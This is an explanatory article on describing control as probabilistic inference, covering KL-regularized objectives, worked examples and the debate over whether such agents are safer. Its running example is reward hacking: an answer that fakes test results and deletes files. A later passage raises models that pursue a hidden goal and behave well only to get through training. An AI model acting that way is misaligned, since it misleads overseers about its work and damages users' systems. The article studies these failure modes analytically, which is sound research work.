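# Does describing control as probabilistic inference change what an agent optimizes?

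## What does it mean to describe control as probabilistic inference?

Control as inference is a way of writing a decision problem as a problem in probability. The more familiar approach is to pick a quantity, such as points in a game or fuel saved on a flight, and ask which actions maximize it. The inference version starts from the agent's default behavior, supposes that the agent does well, and asks which actions are probable given that supposition. The agent then draws its actions from those probabilities. Researchers first developed the idea for robots and other physical systems, and it now also describes a common method for training language models, the systems behind chatbots. Some researchers think that agents of this kind are milder or safer than agents that simply maximize a score. Whether they are right depends on what the description requires of an agent.

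### Policies, rewards and a small example

A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions that assigns a probability to each available action in each situation. A *trajectory* is one complete run of situations and actions. A *reward* is a number that scores an action or a whole trajectory, and *reinforcement learning* is a set of methods for adjusting a policy to increase the reward it receives. A language model is also a policy, as *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Reasoning Rewards* (2026) explains, because it gives a probability distribution over responses for every prompt and generates a response by drawing one from that distribution.

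The *base policy*, π₀, is the distribution over actions before reward influences it. For a language model, this is usually the model before reward-based training. The *proxy reward*, r, is the score the agent receives, and the *true value* is how good an outcome is by the designers' own standard. Reward and value can differ because designers can rarely write down what they want, so they have to score something that tracks it. Language models are most commonly scored by a second model, which learns from people's choices to predict which of two texts a person would prefer. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, note that such a reward model is always a proxy, and that a language model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

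Suppose, then, that a model has to answer one question and has only three answers to choose from. The numbers are purely illustrative.

| Answer | Base probability | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (ordinary) | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| B (good) | 0.0999 | 2 | 2 |
| C (exploit) | 0.0001 | 10 | −10 |

Answer A is fine. Answer B is better, and the base policy gives it about one time in ten. The scoring overrates answer C, which might be a program that prints the expected test results without doing the work and also deletes some files. The base policy gives C once in ten thousand tries. The gap between C's reward of 10 and its true value of −10 is a case of *reward misspecification*, and an agent that earns that reward by giving C is *reward hacking*.

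### Supposing that the agent succeeded

Bayes' rule is the standard way to update probabilities when evidence arrives. It multiplies the *prior*, the probability of each possibility before the evidence, by how probable the evidence would be if that possibility were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The rescaled probabilities are the *posterior*. A decision problem has no obvious place to apply this rule, because it contains actions and rewards but, as the thesis *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) puts it, "nothing there to be inferred".

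The way round this is to make up some evidence. The *optimality variable*, O, is an invented yes-or-no event that stands for "the agent did well", and its probability rises exponentially with reward:

$$p(O = 1 \mid x) \propto \exp(r(x)/\beta)$$

Here x is an answer, exp(y) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power y, and β is the *temperature*, a positive number that sets how strongly reward counts. At β = 5, five extra points of reward make "did well" e times as probable, and a lower β makes the same five points count for more. Nobody observes O, so the usual set-up assumes that its value is yes, as *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) points out. The paper instead proposes inferring which situations and actions the best policy would visit.

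With the base policy as prior and "O = 1" as evidence, Bayes' rule gives

$$\pi(x) = \frac{\pi_0(x)\,\exp(r(x)/\beta)}{Z}$$

where Z is the sum of the numerator over all possible answers. This is the *posterior policy*: the base policy, reweighted by exp(r/β) and rescaled.

Before applying this to the three answers, we have to lower the rewards, because a probability cannot exceed one and exp(10/5) is about 7.4. Subtracting 10 from each gives −9, −8 and 0, and the chances of "did well" become exp(−1.8), exp(−1.6) and exp(0). The subtraction multiplies every weight by the same factor, which cancels when we divide by Z, so the result doesn't change. The much-cited tutorial *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) describes this method, and *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) uses a version of it. We can now imagine the base policy answering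 the question a million times.

| Answer | Times given | Chance of "did well" | Successes | Share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900,000 | 16.5% | about 148,800 | 88.0% |
| B | 99,900 | 20.2% | about 20,200 | 11.9% |
| C | 100 | 100% | 100 | 0.06% |

The last column shows the posterior policy at β = 5. The exploit is now at about six times its base probability, but it is still rare, even though its reward is five times that of the next best answer. Average true value rises slightly, from 1.099 to 1.113, because the gain from B outweighs the loss from C. At this temperature the agent is *mild*, meaning that it stops well short of an extreme action that would score higher. This result holds for β = 5 and these base probabilities, but not if β is low enough.

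### Why an exponential?

Control as inference assumes that the probability of success is exponential in reward. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls this form "a modeling assumption, not a derivation from first principles", and explains that it is chosen to make the posterior match an existing kind of reinforcement learning. Levine grants that the form can look "peculiar and arbitrary" at first.

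The likelihood exp(r/β) is convenient because its logarithm is r/β, so the log-probability of success is reward on a different scale. When a task has many steps, multiplying their success probabilities is equivalent to adding their rewards, and total reward is what reinforcement learning already maximizes. The close fit between inference and reinforcement learning therefore follows from researchers' choice of this likelihood and is not a discovery about how successful agents behave.

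Other choices give different answers. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) uses a logistic sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1 however large the reward gets. *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) shows that a planning algorithm called the cross-entropy method can be described in the same way, except that a plan counts as a success only if its reward exceeds a threshold. Korbak and colleagues suggest a yes-or-no rule for cases such as a chatbot that must never swear.

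Among the three answers, a sigmoid of the reward gives C a probability of 0.013%. A reward threshold just above 1 rules out A and leaves B with 99.9% and C with 0.1%, the same 999-to-1 odds as in the base policy. Such a rule produces a *conditioned base policy*, which is the base policy restricted to the outcomes that count as successes, with their relative probabilities unchanged. We therefore can't say what an agent would do if it succeeded until we define success.

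In tasks with many steps, the posterior covers whole trajectories, and each trajectory's weight is its probability under the base policy and the world's dynamics, times exp(total reward/β). If the world is partly random, conditioning on success makes both good actions and lucky outcomes look more likely, much as a survey of lottery winners would make buying tickets look wise. Levine shows that an agent acting on such a posterior takes unreasonable risks, and fixes this by changing only the policy and leaving the world's probabilities as they are. A language model writing a single response doesn't have this problem, because each word it picks is added to the text with no further randomness.

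### Two choices of base policy

Two measures are useful for comparing policies. *Entropy*, −Σ p log p, measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The base policy in the example has an entropy of 0.33 nats, compared with 1.10 for an even three-way split. *KL divergence*, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution departs from another. The KL divergence of p from q is Σ p log(p/q), the average of log(p/q) over outcomes drawn from p. It is zero only when p and q are identical, and swapping them generally changes its value. The KL divergence of the posterior policy at β = 5 from the base policy is 0.0026 nats; with the two swapped, it is 0.0022.

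Levine's tutorial uses a uniform base policy, which gives every action the same probability. Staying close to a uniform distribution is equivalent to keeping entropy high, as *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) shows in a line of algebra, so researchers call this case *maximum entropy reinforcement learning*. In language-model training, the base policy is a pretrained model, which has already learned from a large body of text what people tend to write. Korbak and colleagues treat that model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) describes a "generalized Bayes update" with a pseudo-likelihood, which is a fair label because no actual data enter through that term.

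The same formula can produce very different behavior under a different base policy. With a uniform base policy over the three answers, the posterior at β = 5 gives C a probability of 73%. The reward and temperature are the same as before, so the earlier result was mild only because the base policy gave C a tiny probability. An argument that "inference" is safe because the pretrained model is well behaved therefore does not apply to an agent with a uniform prior.

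The word "prior" can mislead here, because in statistics a prior usually expresses a belief about an unknown fact, whereas the base policy is only a default way of behaving. Levine remarks that assuming a uniform prior loses no generality, because one can always move a different prior into the reward. Multiplying by π₀ has the same effect as adding β·log π₀ to r. At β = 5, this penalizes answers more the less likely they are under the base policy. A loses about 0.5 points, B about 11.5, and C about 46, which is far more than C's reward of 10.

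### Origins

Levine traces the link between control and inference to Rudolf Kalman, who in 1960 described how an algorithm for estimating a system's state from noisy measurements can also solve a class of control problems. The modern form dates from the 2000s. In *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006), Todorov studied a controller that is penalized for pushing a system away from what it would do if left alone, with the penalty measured as a KL divergence. The best controller multiplies each uncontrolled probability by an exponential of how good the next state is, which gives what is essentially the posterior policy. A move with zero probability beforehand keeps zero probability. In *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (2009), Kappen, Gómez and Opper showed that control problems of this class are identical to inference problems on a network of linked variables,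 but noted that many other control problems fall outside the class. Levine's 2018 tutorial organized this work around the optimality variable. Accounts differ on how the idea reached language models. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers adopted it from control theory in 2019 and after, whereas Dymetman thinks language-model researchers largely rediscovered it independently.

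### Three questions to keep apart

We can't conclude that an agent maximizes nothing just because it does inference, since that also depends on three separate issues.

The posterior policy is exactly the policy that maximizes expected reward minus β times its KL divergence from the base policy, which researchers call the *KL-regularized objective*. Bayesian inference and this optimization therefore give the same policy, and calling it a posterior does not by itself change what the agent does.

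That objective can differ from plain reward maximization. In the example, a pure maximizer gives C every time, while the posterior policy at β = 5 gives it about six times in ten thousand. The size of the difference depends on β, and at β = 0, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* notes, the base policy drops out of the objective.

The posterior policy is a target that a system is trained to approximate, and the trained system may not match it. Korbak and colleagues treat defining the target and approximating it as separate tasks, either of which can fail on its own. Fan states that the equivalence with Bayesian updating concerns the target distribution, and does not claim that practical algorithms attain it exactly. A model trained on the rewards in the example might give C far more often than 0.06% of the time, or might never find it, and neither result would contradict the formula.

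## Which objective does the posterior policy maximize?

Only the posterior policy maximizes the KL-regularized objective. A few lines of algebra prove this for a one-step choice such as the three-answer question. The answer is more complicated when success depends partly on luck.

### The identity, line by line

Let q be any policy the agent might adopt. The KL-regularized objective gives it the score

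$$J(q) = \mathbb{E}_q[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where E_q[r] is the average reward of answers drawn from q. To bring in the posterior policy π(x) = π₀(x)·exp(r(x)/β)/Z, take logarithms of both sides and solve for the reward:

$$r(x) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)} + \beta \log Z$$

Now put this expression in place of r in the objective, and write the KL divergence out as a sum:

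$$J(q) = \beta\log Z + \beta\sum_x q(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)} - \beta\sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

Both sums contain log π₀(x) with the same weight and opposite signs, so it cancels and leaves

$$J(q) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)$$

The first term is the same for every q. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when q and π are identical. So the highest possible score is β·log Z, and only the posterior policy π reaches it.

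Korbak and colleagues start instead from the log-probability that the agent succeeds. They show that the KL-regularized objective J is a lower bound on it, with a gap equal to the KL divergence from the posterior. Fitting a distribution by raising a bound of this kind is called *variational inference*, so an engineer who raises J is doing both reinforcement learning and variational inference. Korbak and colleagues prefer to describe it as variational inference, and they draw conclusions from that description about how to think of language models.

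The two KL divergences in this derivation are easy to confuse. Reducing KL(q‖π₀) alone would return the agent to its base policy and ignore the reward, while reducing KL(q‖π) moves it toward a target that already includes the reward. We therefore learn little about what a system optimizes from the claim that it "matches a target distribution" unless we know what went into the target.

We can check this with the three-answer example at β = 5. Z is about 1.249, so the maximum should be 5 × log 1.249, or about 1.112.

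| Policy | Chance of C | Expected reward | Penalty, β·KL(q‖π₀) | Score J | Shortfall, β·KL(q‖π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.01% | 1.101 | 0 | 1.101 | 0.011 |
| Posterior policy | 0.06% | 1.125 | 0.013 | 1.112 | 0 |
| Base policy with one percentage point moved from A to C | 1.01% | 1.191 | 0.183 | 1.007 | 0.104 |
| Always A | 0% | 1 | 0.527 | 0.473 | 0.639 |
| Always C | 100% | 10 | 46.05 | −36.05 | 37.16 |

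In each row the score and the shortfall add up to 1.112, apart from rounding. The third row shows why the agent avoids the exploit. Giving C one time in a hundred would raise expected reward by 0.09 but add 0.18 to the penalty. This calculation doesn't use true value. If C were a brilliant answer with a true value of +10, the posterior policy would still give it six times in ten thousand.

Researchers call the maximum, β·log Z, the *soft value*. Because Z is the base policy's average of exp(r/β), the soft value is a kind of average reward that gives extra weight to high rewards. It is at least the ordinary average under the base policy (1.101 here) and at most the best available reward (10).

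Because both descriptions have the same solution, researchers can choose whichever is easier to compute. Companies often sell access to their strongest language models without letting customers retrain them, which rules out ordinary reinforcement learning. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) keeps the objective that retraining would have, but samples from the model's posterior policy instead of updating the model. The method runs several copies of a task in parallel, scores the unfinished runs with a small learned model, and periodically drops weak runs and duplicates strong ones. If the scores were exact, the surviving runs would approach the posterior as the number of copies grew. On tasks in online shopping, simulated science experiments and Minecraft-style crafting, the method beat prompting alone. With enough computing power, it also beat a standard reinforcement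 learning method that retrains a model.

### Is the base policy a belief or a preference?

Levine's trick of moving the base policy into the reward turns the objective into

$$J(q) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[r + \beta\log\pi_0\big] + \beta H(q)$$

where H(q) is the entropy of q. What remains is an agent with a uniform base policy, a bonus for entropy and an adjusted reward, and it gives each answer exactly as often as before.

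Conversely, we can move the reward into the prior. An agent whose base policy is the old posterior, and which receives no reward, also behaves identically. So do endless intermediate versions that move only part of the reward. Someone who saw only the agent's answers could not tell whether C is rare because the base policy made it unlikely or because the reward penalizes it heavily. To that extent, whether we call the base policy a "belief" or a "preference" is a convention.

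The convention has limits, though. The adjusted reward contains β, so the two versions agree only at the temperature used for the conversion. A language model's base policy and its reward also come from different data and so have different errors, and a developer fixing an error still has to know which of the two caused it.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has made a more general version of this point. Writing as johnswentworth in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021), he starts from any utility function u, meaning any numerical score for states of the world, and builds a probability distribution from it:

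$$M(x) \propto \exp(\alpha\,u(x)), \quad \alpha > 0$$

In information theory, the best code for a distribution M gives each state x a description of length −log M(x), so probable states get short descriptions and improbable states get long ones. States with high utility are probable under M, so maximizing expected utility is the same as minimizing the average description length. In the example from Wentworth's post, M is a model in which there is probably a house on the site. A pile of lumber takes many bits to describe in that code, and a builder shortens the description by turning the lumber into a house.

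The average description length then splits into two parts:

$$-\mathbb{E}_q[\log M] = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,M)$$

So a plain utility maximizer also partly makes the world match a model. With a uniform base policy, the KL-regularized agent minimizes only KL(q‖M), while the plain maximizer minimizes KL(q‖M) plus the entropy of q, so it gains by being predictable.

In the three-answer example, if u is the proxy reward and α = 1/5, M is the posterior for a uniform base policy at β = 5, with A at 12%, B at 15% and C, as before, at 73%. An agent that matches M has a KL divergence of zero and an entropy of 0.77 nats, for a total of 0.77. An agent that always gives C has a KL divergence of 0.31 and no entropy, for a total of 0.31. The plain maximizer minimizes the total, so it always gives C, while the KL-regularized agent minimizes only the divergence, so it matches M.

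According to the post, the agent cannot change the entropy in some settings, for example because of the laws of thermodynamics. One can also arrange this artificially by adding random variables that M doesn't depend on to the description of the world. In those cases only the KL divergence is left to minimize, so maximizing utility is exactly the same as matching a model. The description "makes the world look like its model" therefore can't be evidence that an agent is mild, because it fits every expected-utility maximizer.

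Readers of the post raised two objections that also bear on the posterior policy. localdeity pointed out that optimizing need not compress much. If the world has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states and the agent dislikes a quarter of them, avoiding all the disliked ones shortens the description only from 100 bits to 99.58. Daniel Kokotajlo asked what happens when utility has no upper limit, since the exponentials may then add up to infinity and no normalized M would exist. Wentworth replied that one can leave M unnormalized and only compare the lengths of different descriptions. That works for ranking outcomes, but an agent that samples its actions from the posterior policy needs actual probabilities, which don't exist if Z is infinite.

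### When success is partly luck

So far, the agent's answer has fully determined the outcome. Suppose instead that the agent can choose between a sure reward of 3 and a gamble that pays 10 with probability 10% and otherwise nothing. The base policy chooses each half the time, and β = 1. The gamble pays 1 on average, so it is the worse choice.

Exact conditioning on success gives every run of the base policy a weight of exp(reward). The gamble collects

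$$0.1\,e^{10} + 0.9\,e^{0} \approx 2203.6$$

and the sure option collects e³ ≈ 20.1. The gamble wins by about 110 to 1, so the conditioned agent picks it 99.1% of the time. A winning run has about 22,000 times the weight of a losing one. Among the weighted runs that include the gamble, 99.96% are wins. The calculation has raised the odds of the dice from 10% to near certainty, which no agent can do.

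Levine's correction keeps the gamble's odds at 10%. For a single decision, this means averaging the reward before taking the exponential. The weights are then e¹ for the gamble and e³ for the sure option, so the agent takes the sure option 88% of the time.

| Policy | Takes the sure 3 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 50% | 2.00 |
| Exact conditioning | 0.9% | 1.02 |
| Conditioning with the dice held fixed | 88% | 2.76 |
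| Plain maximizer | 100% | 3.00 |

Exact conditioning makes the agent do worse than its base policy on the reward it conditioned on. If that reward is correct, exact conditioning is a bad way to choose actions. Anyone arguing that inference makes agents cautious has to specify the corrected version, because an agent using the uncorrected one takes unlikely gambles that a plain maximizer would refuse.

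The identity still holds here, but for joint distributions over actions and outcomes. Exact conditioning finds the best such distribution, as though the agent could change the outcome probabilities, subject to a KL penalty. It assigns the gamble its soft value, log 2203.6 ≈ 7.7, although the true average is 1.

*Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues, 2025) separates two penalties, one for changing the policy and one for changing the world's probabilities. Weighting them equally reproduces exact conditioning, and forbidding any change to the world's probabilities reproduces Levine's version. Reversing the sign of the second penalty produces a pessimistic agent, which plans as though bad outcomes were more likely than they are. In our example, this agent values the gamble at about 0.11 and takes the sure option 95% of the time. Describing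 control as inference therefore does not determine an agent's attitude to risk, which is set separately.

A designer who targets the conditioned distribution must still choose how to approximate it. No policy can match it exactly, because no policy controls the environment's randomness, and which policy is closest depends on the order of the arguments in the KL divergence. Let p be the distribution of runs that a policy produces and p* the conditioned distribution. Bhole and colleagues show that minimizing KL(p‖p*) gives the policy with the dynamics held fixed, while minimizing KL(p*‖p) gives the policy from exact conditioning. Both are equally legitimate ways to approximate the target, but in the gamble the first produces an agent that plays safe 88% of the time and the second produces one that gambles 99% of the time.

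Engineers still use the exact version because it is convenient. Its value equation is linear, which makes it easier to solve. They can estimate the solution by simulating the base policy many times, and can combine solutions to simple tasks into solutions to harder ones. If the world is deterministic, the posterior has no random outcomes to bias, so all these versions coincide.

Software agents that call outside tools are an intermediate case, because a tool can return different results on different tries. Hwang and colleagues fold the environment's randomness into the base policy, so in theory their value function has the same optimistic form that overrates the gamble. Two features of their method reduce this problem. They train the scoring model to predict ordinary total reward, which is simpler to estimate. They also run many copies of a task and keep the best, so some of the luck they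 select for has already happened. That justification doesn't apply to an agent that gets a single attempt in a world it can't rerun.

### When success depends on later choices

Conditioning on success can also mislead an agent when only the agent's own choices are random. *Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2025) illustrates this with a mountain race. A runner starts by taking either a ridge trail or a forest trail, and each trail forks once. On the ridge, the upper branch leads quickly to the finish and certain success, while the lower branch ends in a chasm. In the forest, both branches lead to a slower finish, which counts as a success with probability 3/4. The base policy flips a fair coin at every fork.

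Under the base policy, half the runs that take the ridge succeed, as do three quarters of those that take the forest. The conditioned agent chooses between them in the ratio 1/2 to 3/4, so it takes the ridge 40% of the time and the forest 60%. If it takes the ridge, it conditions on success again at the next fork and always takes the upper branch, because no successful run ever took the lower one. The ridge is therefore completely safe for this agent, but it still usually takes the forest because it weighs the ridge by the success rate of the base policy, which takes each branch half the time.

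Karwowski and Douglas trace the problem to a mix-up about which policy later choices follow. Conditioning uses each action's chance of success if later choices follow the base policy, but an agent that is going to act on the result needs the chance of success if they follow its own policy. If the agent used its own later behavior, the ratio would be 1 to 3/4, and it would take the ridge 57% of the time. Its overall chance of success would rise from 85% to 89%, compared with 62.5% for the base policy and 100% for a runner who always takes the ridge.

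*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) calls this mismatch *predictor-policy incoherence* and describes how it arises when a predictive model is used to imitate a successful agent. In its example, a model learns from players who pick their cards at random. Opening with a diamond is the best strategy, but only for a player who follows it up correctly, and most of the random players do not. Two thirds of the winners therefore opened with a heart. The model predicts this correctly, so when it plays as a winner, it opens with a heart two times in three, even though it would have played perfectly after a diamond. More data would not help, because the prediction is already right.

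The incoherent agent in the mountain race still maximizes the KL-regularized objective exactly. The reward here is the logarithm of the chance of success, with β = 1. A runner who plans to take the ridge and then the upper branch gets a reward of log 1 = 0, minus a penalty of log 2 ≈ 0.69 for overriding the coin at the second fork. The forest gives log 3/4 ≈ −0.29 and requires no override. Exponentiating −0.69 and −0.29 gives back 1/2 and 3/4. The 1/2 is the predicted chance that the base policy takes the upper branch, and its negative logarithm is the penalty for departing from the base policy.

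Incoherence is therefore a flaw if the engineer only wants the runner to finish and used the base policy because it was available, since the agent then underrates its own competence, but not if the penalty is there to keep the agent close to the base policy. The effect also compounds with each fork. If the ridge had ten forks in a row, each with one safe branch, the base policy would survive the ridge once in 1,024 tries. The conditioned agent would choose the ridge about 0.13% of the time, even though it would never fall. The same discount applies to any plan that needs ten such unlikely steps, whether the plan is useful or harmful.

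Karwowski and Douglas prove that retraining an agent on its own runs removes the incoherence in the limit and brings the agent closer to a plain reward maximizer. Their results are theorems, with numerical checks on toy problems, so they don't show how much incoherence there is in large trained models. They do cite one piece of outside evidence, a finding by Laidlaw and colleagues that reinforcement learning with neural networks tends to succeed in environments where the actions that look best under random play really are the best, and tends to fail elsewhere. We would expect this if common algorithms evaluated early actions as though the agent would act carelessly later, but Karwowski and Douglas leave a precise version of the link to future work.

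### When the agent does not know the environment

In all these examples the agent knew the odds and the rewards. A reinforcement learning agent usually has to discover them, which sometimes means trying an action to see what happens. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) argues that the standard framework leaves this out. The agent computes what is called a posterior, but it need not bear any relation to what the agent should believe about which action is best.

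The paper's simplest example has N actions and many rounds. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1, and actions 3 to N always give slightly less, such as 0.999. Action 2 gives either +2 every time or −2 every time, and the agent thinks the two are equally likely. The sensible plan is to try action 2 once, then keep choosing it if the reward is +2 and otherwise switch to action 1 for good. On average, this plan earns 1.5 points less in total than the agent would earn if it knew action 2's reward from the start.

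An agent that follows the standard method puts its current estimate of each reward into the exponential. The estimate for action 2 is 0, the average of +2 and −2. With 100 actions and β = 1, the agent tries action 2 about once in 270 rounds, and with β = 0.2 about once in 15,000. It spreads its other choices mostly over 98 actions that it knows are not the best. O'Donoghue and colleagues find that the total loss grows in proportion to N at the best temperature, and typically exponentially at others.

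They propose a small change, which turns out to be an existing algorithm called *K-learning*. Instead of taking the exponential of the average estimate, the agent takes the average of the exponential over everything it considers possible. For action 2 the weight becomes

$$\tfrac12 e^{2/\beta} + \tfrac12 e^{-2/\beta}$$

and at β = 0.2 the agent tries action 2 on 43% of rounds until it learns the answer.

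This is the same operation that made the agent reckless with the dice, but here the agent is unsure about a different kind of thing. Dice are just as uncertain after a throw as before it, so optimism about them hurts the agent repeatedly. The payoff of action 2 is fixed, and a single try reveals it, so optimism causes at most one bad round and may improve the result of every later one. An agent that does inference well has to treat these kinds of uncertainty differently, and the optimality variable alone gives it no way to do so.

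The same weakness shows up in longer tasks. In the DeepSea test, an agent starts in the top left corner of a grid and moves down one row at each step, going either left or right. Every move to the right carries a small penalty, and the only reward is in the bottom right corner, so the agent finds it only by going right every time. O'Donoghue and colleagues compared soft Q-learning, a standard algorithm from the inference family, with K-learning and *Thompson sampling*, an old method that draws one possible world from the agent's beliefs and acts as if it were true. K-learning and Thompson sampling performed well as the grid grew, but soft Q-learning did not. Versions with neural networks gave similar results. O'Donoghue and colleagues also say that inference-style algorithms can perform extremely well when exploration is not the hard part, which helps to explain their popularity.

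*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* proposes a more thorough fix, which is to use the agent's current beliefs to infer which states and actions the optimal policy would visit. This method doesn't need an invented likelihood.

A chain of states shows why an agent must consider which states the best policy would reach, as well as which actions it would take. At each state the agent can move right for a tiny penalty or leave with zero reward, and the reward at the last state is either +1 or −1 with equal probability. Only two plans make sense, which are to leave at once or to go all the way. Soft Q-learning leaves with probability one half at every state, so in a chain of 20 states it reaches the end about once in 524,000 attempts. Using the probability that moving right is best at each state does no better, since that probability is always one half. The agent has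 to use the probability that moving right is best given that the best policy would have reached the current state. After one step to the right this probability is 100%, because the best policy would take that step only if the final reward were +1. An agent that reasons this way reaches the end in two attempts on average.

These probabilities are usually intractable to compute exactly, so the paper approximates them with a method called VAPOR. The method adds two terms to expected reward: a bonus for trying uncertain actions and an entropy term weighted separately for each situation and action. The paper proves a limit on how much reward the agent loses while it learns. In tests on 57 Atari games, a simplified version matched a comparable agent's best score after about half as much play.

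Unlike the KL penalty in the posterior policy's objective, the entropy term in the simplified version shrinks as the agent learns, because its weight is the agent's remaining uncertainty. At zero uncertainty, the objective is plain expected reward. The entropy term therefore doesn't keep the agent mild in the three-answer question. There the agent already knows all the scores, so it is certain that C has the highest one, and if it infers correctly which answer is best, it gives C every time. Its uncertainty could only be about the proxy reward, so resolving it doesn't reveal that C deletes files. The posterior policy at β = 5 rarely gives C because its objective penalizes departures from the base policy, and that penalty remains however much the agent learns.

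## Who says inference-based agents are safer, and do their arguments hold?

Researchers who favor inference-based agents worry about different dangers. Korbak and colleagues want to stop language models from collapsing onto one answer. Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, hopes that the posterior policy is a predictor with no aims of its own. Supporters of *active inference*, a theory from neuroscience, would replace the reward with a probability distribution over what the agent should observe. Each points to a real advantage, but it comes mostly from choosing a good distribution. The same formulas produce a dangerous agent when the distribution is bad.

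### The KL penalty and collapse onto one answer

Korbak and colleagues argue that without a KL penalty, a language model that maximizes reward will end up producing only the highest-scoring text, or the few that tie for it. Studies of translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation have found signs of this *distribution collapse*, with less fluent and less varied output. Even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, the maximizing policy would still produce one text, which Korbak and colleagues think nobody would want from a language model. Keeping a full distribution can show how uncertain the model is, and using several samples often gives a better answer than the single most probable text.

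The penalty prevents the collapse. Korbak and colleagues argue that it follows from treating the pretrained model as a prior, so it isn't an arbitrary patch. They also credit it for the method's success. Reinforcement learning without the penalty degrades the model, while Generative Distributional Control, which matches a target distribution and is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets comparable results. They conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models.

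This comparison is a good reason to keep the model close to a pretrained one. It doesn't show that inference itself makes an agent safer, because both successful methods include a pretrained model in their target. An agent with a uniform base policy could match its target just as closely, and at β = 5 it would usually output the exploit, C.

Some collapse also comes from the training process rather than the objective. In an example from Korbak, a model rewarded for any text containing the word "Paris" ended up repeating the word as often as it could. Every text with the word earned the same reward, so varied texts would have satisfied the objective equally well.

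Korbak and colleagues themselves say that collapse is a different problem from reward misspecification. In the three-answer question, an agent that always gives B has collapsed completely, yet it earns the highest true value available. If there were a million ways to write exploit C, an agent that chose evenly among them would have an entropy of 13.8 nats, compared with 0.33 for the base policy, but it would delete files every time. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that some collapse might be good for safety, since a model with very varied output will sometimes say things that no human would.

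Korbak also posted the argument online, where Paul Christiano, one of the developers of training on human feedback, objected to its starting point. Christiano wrote that the best action is not random, so a policy often should settle on whatever output looks best. When people want several attempts at a problem, an attempt that repeats an earlier failure is worth little, and designers can include that in the reward. He saw no reason why staying close to internet text would be a good way to get varied answers. Ideally, he thought, designers would work out what they care about and optimize that, and he called staying close to the base model "more of a hack". He did think the penalty for moving away from the base model was useful during training, because it keeps the model exploring and slows its changes enough for the reward model to keep up.

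Hubinger disagreed. Christiano's plan depends on people eventually giving good feedback, even on something as hard to check as whether a model is telling the truth, and Hubinger did not expect that to succeed. If the feedback remains bad, staying close to existing data is an important protection against optimizing for it.

We can quantify this disagreement with the three-answer question. The table gives the average true value of each policy's answers at β = 5, first with the original reward, which is too high for C, and then with a corrected reward, which is −10 for C.

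| Policy | Reward overrates C | Reward is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Plain maximizer | −10.00 | 2.00 |
| Posterior policy, original base policy | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| Posterior policy, uniform base policy | −6.90 | 1.00 |

Staying close to the base policy gives up 0.88 points per answer if the reward is correct and avoids losing about 11 points if it isn't, so it is worthwhile if the chance of an error like this one is above roughly 7%. Christiano hopes to reduce that chance by improving the reward, but Hubinger doubts that anyone can reduce it enough. The agent in the last row also does inference, but it does nearly as badly as the maximizer when the reward is wrong. The safety in this argument therefore comes from the prior, which almost never gives C in this example.

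Korbak thought the dispute depended on what people want from a language model. Closeness to existing text is only a means to an end if they want a decision-maker that acts in the world, but it may be valuable in itself if they want a model of a distribution over texts.

### Is the posterior policy a predictor?

Hubinger wants a model that predicts the world well. He and his colleagues treat a pretrained language model as a predictor of the data a collection process will produce, much as another model might predict the next frame from a camera. A prompt is then a condition, and the model predicts how a document that begins that way would probably continue. To get research on a hard problem, a user could condition the model on a trustworthy human researcher starting the project, then ask what that person has written a year later.

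A pure predictor of this kind would choose each output only for its accuracy. It would not steer the world toward anything, even toward being easier to predict. Hubinger and colleagues also think training is more likely to instill the goal of accurate prediction than most other goals, because predicting the next word is simple to specify for a model that already understands the world, whereas satisfying human preferences is complicated. When the intended goal is complicated, they argue, training is more likely to produce a system that has a simpler goal of its own and behaves well only to get through training.

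Reward is a more flexible way to impose a condition than a prompt, because it can specify what an acceptable text is like without supplying the text. This leads to Hubinger and colleagues' *RLHF conditioning hypothesis*, which is that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) produces a predictor that applies some condition to the pretrained distribution, rather than an agent that pursues reward. They call the hypothesis "plausible, but uncertain".

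The hypothesis requires that the pretrained model be a predictor and that further training leave it one. Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways the second requirement could fail. First, a model that predicts people must contain some machinery for planning, since people plan. Training it to be helpful might at first make it predict a very helpful agent, and later strip away everything except that agent's planning, which would then control the model's own behavior. Second, a complicated condition could take more information to store than a simple agent that works out for itself what earns reward, so training might favor the agent. Prompting avoids this second problem because the user supplies the condition each time.

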